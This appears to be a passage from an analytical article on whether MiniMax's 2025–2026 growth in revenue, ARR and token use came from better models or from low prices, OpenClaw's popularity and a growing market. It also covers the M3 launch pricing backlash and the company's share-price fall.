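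MiniMax's best evidence that better models brought it more users dates from late 2025, when it released M2, a coding and agent model. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use models from many companies, M2 was the first Chinese model to process more than 50 billion tokens in a day, according to MiniMax. M2.5 topped OpenRouter's rankings after its release in February 2026. OpenRouter is a useful test because developers can easily switch models there, so advertising should matter less than it does for consumer apps.

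MiniMax's own figures also show growth in usage and customers. In February 2026 customers used over six times as many M2-series tokens per day as in December, and four times as many people registered on the Open Platform. The company had 214,000 enterprise customers and developers at the end of 2025. By August 2026 it had more than 2 million, according to 财经网's *MiniMax 8 月 ARR 超 8 亿美元，B 端收入占比已升至 80%* (2026).

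Revenue grew by 158.9% in 2025, to US$79.0 million, even though MiniMax cut its marketing. It then reached US$116.6 million in the first half of 2026. The company's annual and interim accounts give these figures, in millions of US dollars, with the middle column found by subtraction:

| | January to June 2025 | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | 21.2 | 31.9 | 42.6 |
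| Open Platform and other enterprise services | 9.2 | 16.8 | 73.9 |
| Total | 30.4 | 48.6 | 116.6 |

Enterprise revenue more than quadrupled from one half-year to the next, while consumer revenue grew by a third. This fits the threshold argument, since businesses and developers are more likely than consumers to need long tasks done correctly.

Yan has also reported that MiniMax's annualised recurring revenue (ARR), which scales current recurring revenue up to a full year, rose from over US$150 million in February 2026 to over US$800 million in August. About 80% came from business customers, up from about 30% a year earlier. Yicai pointed out that ARR is not the same as revenue already recognised in a company's accounts.

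The February figure implies revenue of about US$12.5 million a month, close to MiniMax's first-quarter average of about US$13.8 million. The August figure implies about US$67 million a month, compared with a second-quarter average of US$25 million. Revenue would have had to grow very quickly over the summer to reach that level, and the accounts don't show whether it did because they end in June.

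MiniMax says that better models were the main driver of ARR. It points out that M3 cost the same as the M2 series but was more capable, which attracted new customers and gave existing ones more uses for it. That is plausible, but the whole market was growing. A reporter from the business outlet Huxiu, who spent June 2026 inside MiniMax, quoted a remark that the industry had grown 20-fold in six months. MiniMax's token use also rose 20-fold between January and July. The remark was loose, but if it is roughly right, MiniMax kept up with the market but didn't gain share.

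### Low prices

Price is the most obvious alternative explanation. The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half* attributed the growth to demand for cheaper Chinese models, including DeepSeek's.

One way to look for falling prices is to compare revenue with tokens. ARR grew about 5.3-fold from February to August, and tokens grew 20-fold from January to July. Taken at face value, this means that revenue per token fell by 73%. But the two periods are a month apart, and token use was rising very fast at the start of the year. ARR also includes consumer subscriptions, which have less to do with tokens. Adjusting for these differences gives a much smaller fall:

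| Comparison | Revenue growth | Token growth | Revenue per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures, a month apart | 5.3-fold | 20-fold | Down 73% |
| Both from February to July | About 4-fold | About 8-fold | Down by about half |
| The same months, business revenue only | About 6-fold | About 8-fold | Down by about a quarter |

The last two rows are estimates that assume steady monthly growth. The last row also assumes that business customers provided half of ARR in February. Revenue per token probably fell, but the published figures don't show by how much.

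The average price per token could also have fallen without any price cut, as agents took over more of the work. An agent resends much of the same material to the model at every step, and model developers charge far less for text that the model has recently processed. For M4, MiniMax's Chinese price is RMB 5 per million new input tokens but only RMB 0.3 for repeated ones, according to 证券时报's *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署*.

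On the August results call, Yan said M3.1 should cost about a third as much to run as M3 did at its launch, Yicai reported. He said MiniMax would then cut its prices, which he expected to bring more users and higher token use.

This complicates his claim but doesn't refute it. A company can lower a model's price through better engineering, which is also technical progress, or by selling at a loss, which is closer to buying users with advertising. MiniMax reported that the cost of running its M2 models fell by more than half between December 2025 and February 2026, so at least some of its low prices came from engineering.

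### OpenClaw

MiniMax also benefited from OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks with whichever model the user chooses. OpenClaw became very popular in early 2026. Its founder had used M2.1 while building it and recommended the model online.

Xue attributed much of MiniMax's success with OpenClaw to price. He said running the agent on the most expensive models could cost US$500 to US$1,000 in two or three days, which few people could afford. MiniMax's model was good enough for the job and much cheaper.

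On the March call, an analyst from the investment bank CICC asked whether the jump in token use was a one-off caused partly by OpenClaw. Yan replied that it was the start of a long-term trend. The accounts so far support him, as MiniMax's revenue rose 81.8% from the first quarter to the second even though enthusiasm for OpenClaw had begun to cool by the spring.

OpenClaw also partly fits what Yan and Xue describe, since an agent that fails at most tasks wouldn't have become popular at any price. But the tool and most of the progress that made agents possible came from outside MiniMax. MiniMax contributed by having a capable, cheap model ready when people wanted one.

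MiniMax didn't keep that advantage for long. It released M2.7 on 18 March, and over the next two months Moonshot, DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Zhipu, released stronger models. Users began to find M2.7 inadequate, and an employee told the Huxiu reporter that 60% of the problems users reported concerned the model itself. This is some of the better evidence for Yan's claim, because it shows customers noticing when a model falls behind.

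### DeepSeek and Doubao

DeepSeek's rise in January 2025 is the best-known case in Yan's favour. A week after DeepSeek released R1, its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, with little advertising. Besides the model's quality, it helped that the app was free, the weights were open, and newspapers around the world covered the low cost of DeepSeek's models and the fall in American technology shares that followed. Still, the publicity began with a model that people found surprisingly good.

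By contrast, the growth of Doubao, the assistant made by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, suggests that distribution also matters. ByteDance could promote Doubao through Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and other apps that people already used every day. Doubao overtook DeepSeek in monthly users in China during 2025. ByteDance also invested heavily in its models, so distribution alone doesn't explain this growth. But once several assistants can answer everyday questions well, many people will use the one they come across first.

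The two cases suggest that quality matters most when a model can do something its rivals can't. Yan's strategy seems to allow for this, since he said MiniMax had chosen not to build general assistants such as Doubao and ChatGPT.

### The M3 launch

Customers can object to a better model, as they did with M3, which MiniMax released on 1 June 2026. M3 could work with images and video as well as text, handle a million tokens at once, and operate a computer. Huxiu reported that it beat GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability.

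On the same day, MiniMax replaced its Coding Plan, a subscription, with a Token Plan that charged by the token. Some users found that the same work now used up their allowance much faster. MiniMax hadn't announced the change by text message or in the product, and many developers discovered it only when they logged in. Some demanded refunds, and others said they would cancel. That evening the company apologised for not consulting users and for mishandling the weekly limits of existing customers. Its shares, which had risen by more than 7% in the morning, closed down 15.71%.

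The Huxiu reporter watched the argument that followed inside the company. A technical manager demanded to know how the Open Platform team had set the prices, and the team changed the plans within an hour. Employees said the new system was meant to make it easier to use a stronger model, because the old one needed a separate conversion for every model. They had decided that charging by the token was inevitable and saw no reason to wait. Several said they had focused entirely on the model's intelligence. MiniMax had given the reporter unusual access, which may have made the account more sympathetic, though it is still not flattering.

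Yan later apologised to his staff because the results had fallen short of expectations. One employee said the plan from then on was to make the model good.

That answer fits Yan's philosophy, but the complaints on launch day were mainly about price and trust. A stronger model doesn't help a developer whose monthly allowance runs out in a week. The launch is therefore evidence against a simple version of his claim that quality is enough. MiniMax still grew, and its ARR passed US$800 million less than three months later. The angriest customers may have been individual developers who brought in little of the revenue.

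### The share price

MiniMax's shares peaked at HK$1,330 in March. By early November they had fallen 88%, to about HK$156, according to the Shanghai outlet Guancha. They closed at a record low of HK$87.40 on 25 November.

Critics gave several reasons:

- **Competition.** Huxiu pointed to the cooling of OpenClaw and DeepSeek's price cut for its V4 model. Growth in MiniMax's consumer revenue had also slowed, from 181% in the first nine months of 2025 to 82% in the last quarter.
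- **Losses.** MiniMax's adjusted net loss, which leaves out items such as share-based pay, rose from US$138.7 million in the first half of 2025 to US$293.0 million a year later.
- **Scarcity.** An analyst at UBS said that investors had paid extra because few model developers were listed anywhere in the world, DoNews reported. OpenAI and Anthropic were by then preparing to list as well.
- **Supply of shares.** Only about 5% of MiniMax's shares were available to trade before July, when early investors became free to sell theirs.

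MiniMax replied that its models would keep improving and its costs would keep falling. Yan said on the August call that better models would continue to drive ARR, according to 信報's *稀宇科技:未來ARR增長續由模型能力提升推動*. Xue said the company had more than US$3 billion in cash after raising HK$16 billion in July. In the autumn podcast interview, Yan argued that AI companies would become profitable by making models cheaper to run rather than by raising prices.

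The share price is weak evidence for either side. At its highest close, in March, the stock market valued MiniMax at about 330 times its February ARR. In early November it was worth less than nine times its August ARR. Much of the fall must reflect an unrealistic earlier price, because the business had grown more than fivefold in between. With so few shares on the market, a few buyers could have pushed that earlier price up.

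Investors also didn't respond consistently to new models. MiniMax's shares fell after M3. 金融界's *MiniMax发布新一代Flash模型！股价高开低走，一度大跌6.21%，距历史最高点回调超87%* (2026) reported that they also fell on 20 October, the morning after the company released M3.1 Flash, which cost 70% less to use. On 4 December, the day after M4 came out, they rose by more than 45% before losing much of the gain.

### Tokens and ARR as the new growth metrics

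MiniMax now reports tokens and ARR much as app companies report daily users. ARR is a better measure than daily users because it counts only what customers pay. But a company can increase ARR by selling below cost, and ARR based on one good month may not last.

Token use is easier to inflate, because an agent that takes 40 steps to finish a job uses more tokens than one that takes ten, even if the second is the better agent. MiniMax says agents are increasing token use much faster than the numbers of users and messages are growing. A 20-fold rise in tokens therefore doesn't mean that customers got 20 times as much useful work done.

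Since criticising the user-data loop, Yan has described a different one. Lower running costs attract customers and help improve the models, so business growth and better models support each other, according to 杨 (2026), in *MiniMax创始人闫俊杰：将一直开源直到实现AGI*. Unlike the loop he rejected, this one doesn't depend on collecting users' data, but it still gives MiniMax a reason to pursue growth for the sake of its models.

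How MiniMax chooses between customers and researchers when both need the same chips would show whether growth has become its goal again. Yan said in August that the company divides its computing power according to the stage of its models, customer demand and the expected return. He said that training text models gets about four times as much computing power as training video models, but he didn't give the ratio between training models and serving customers.
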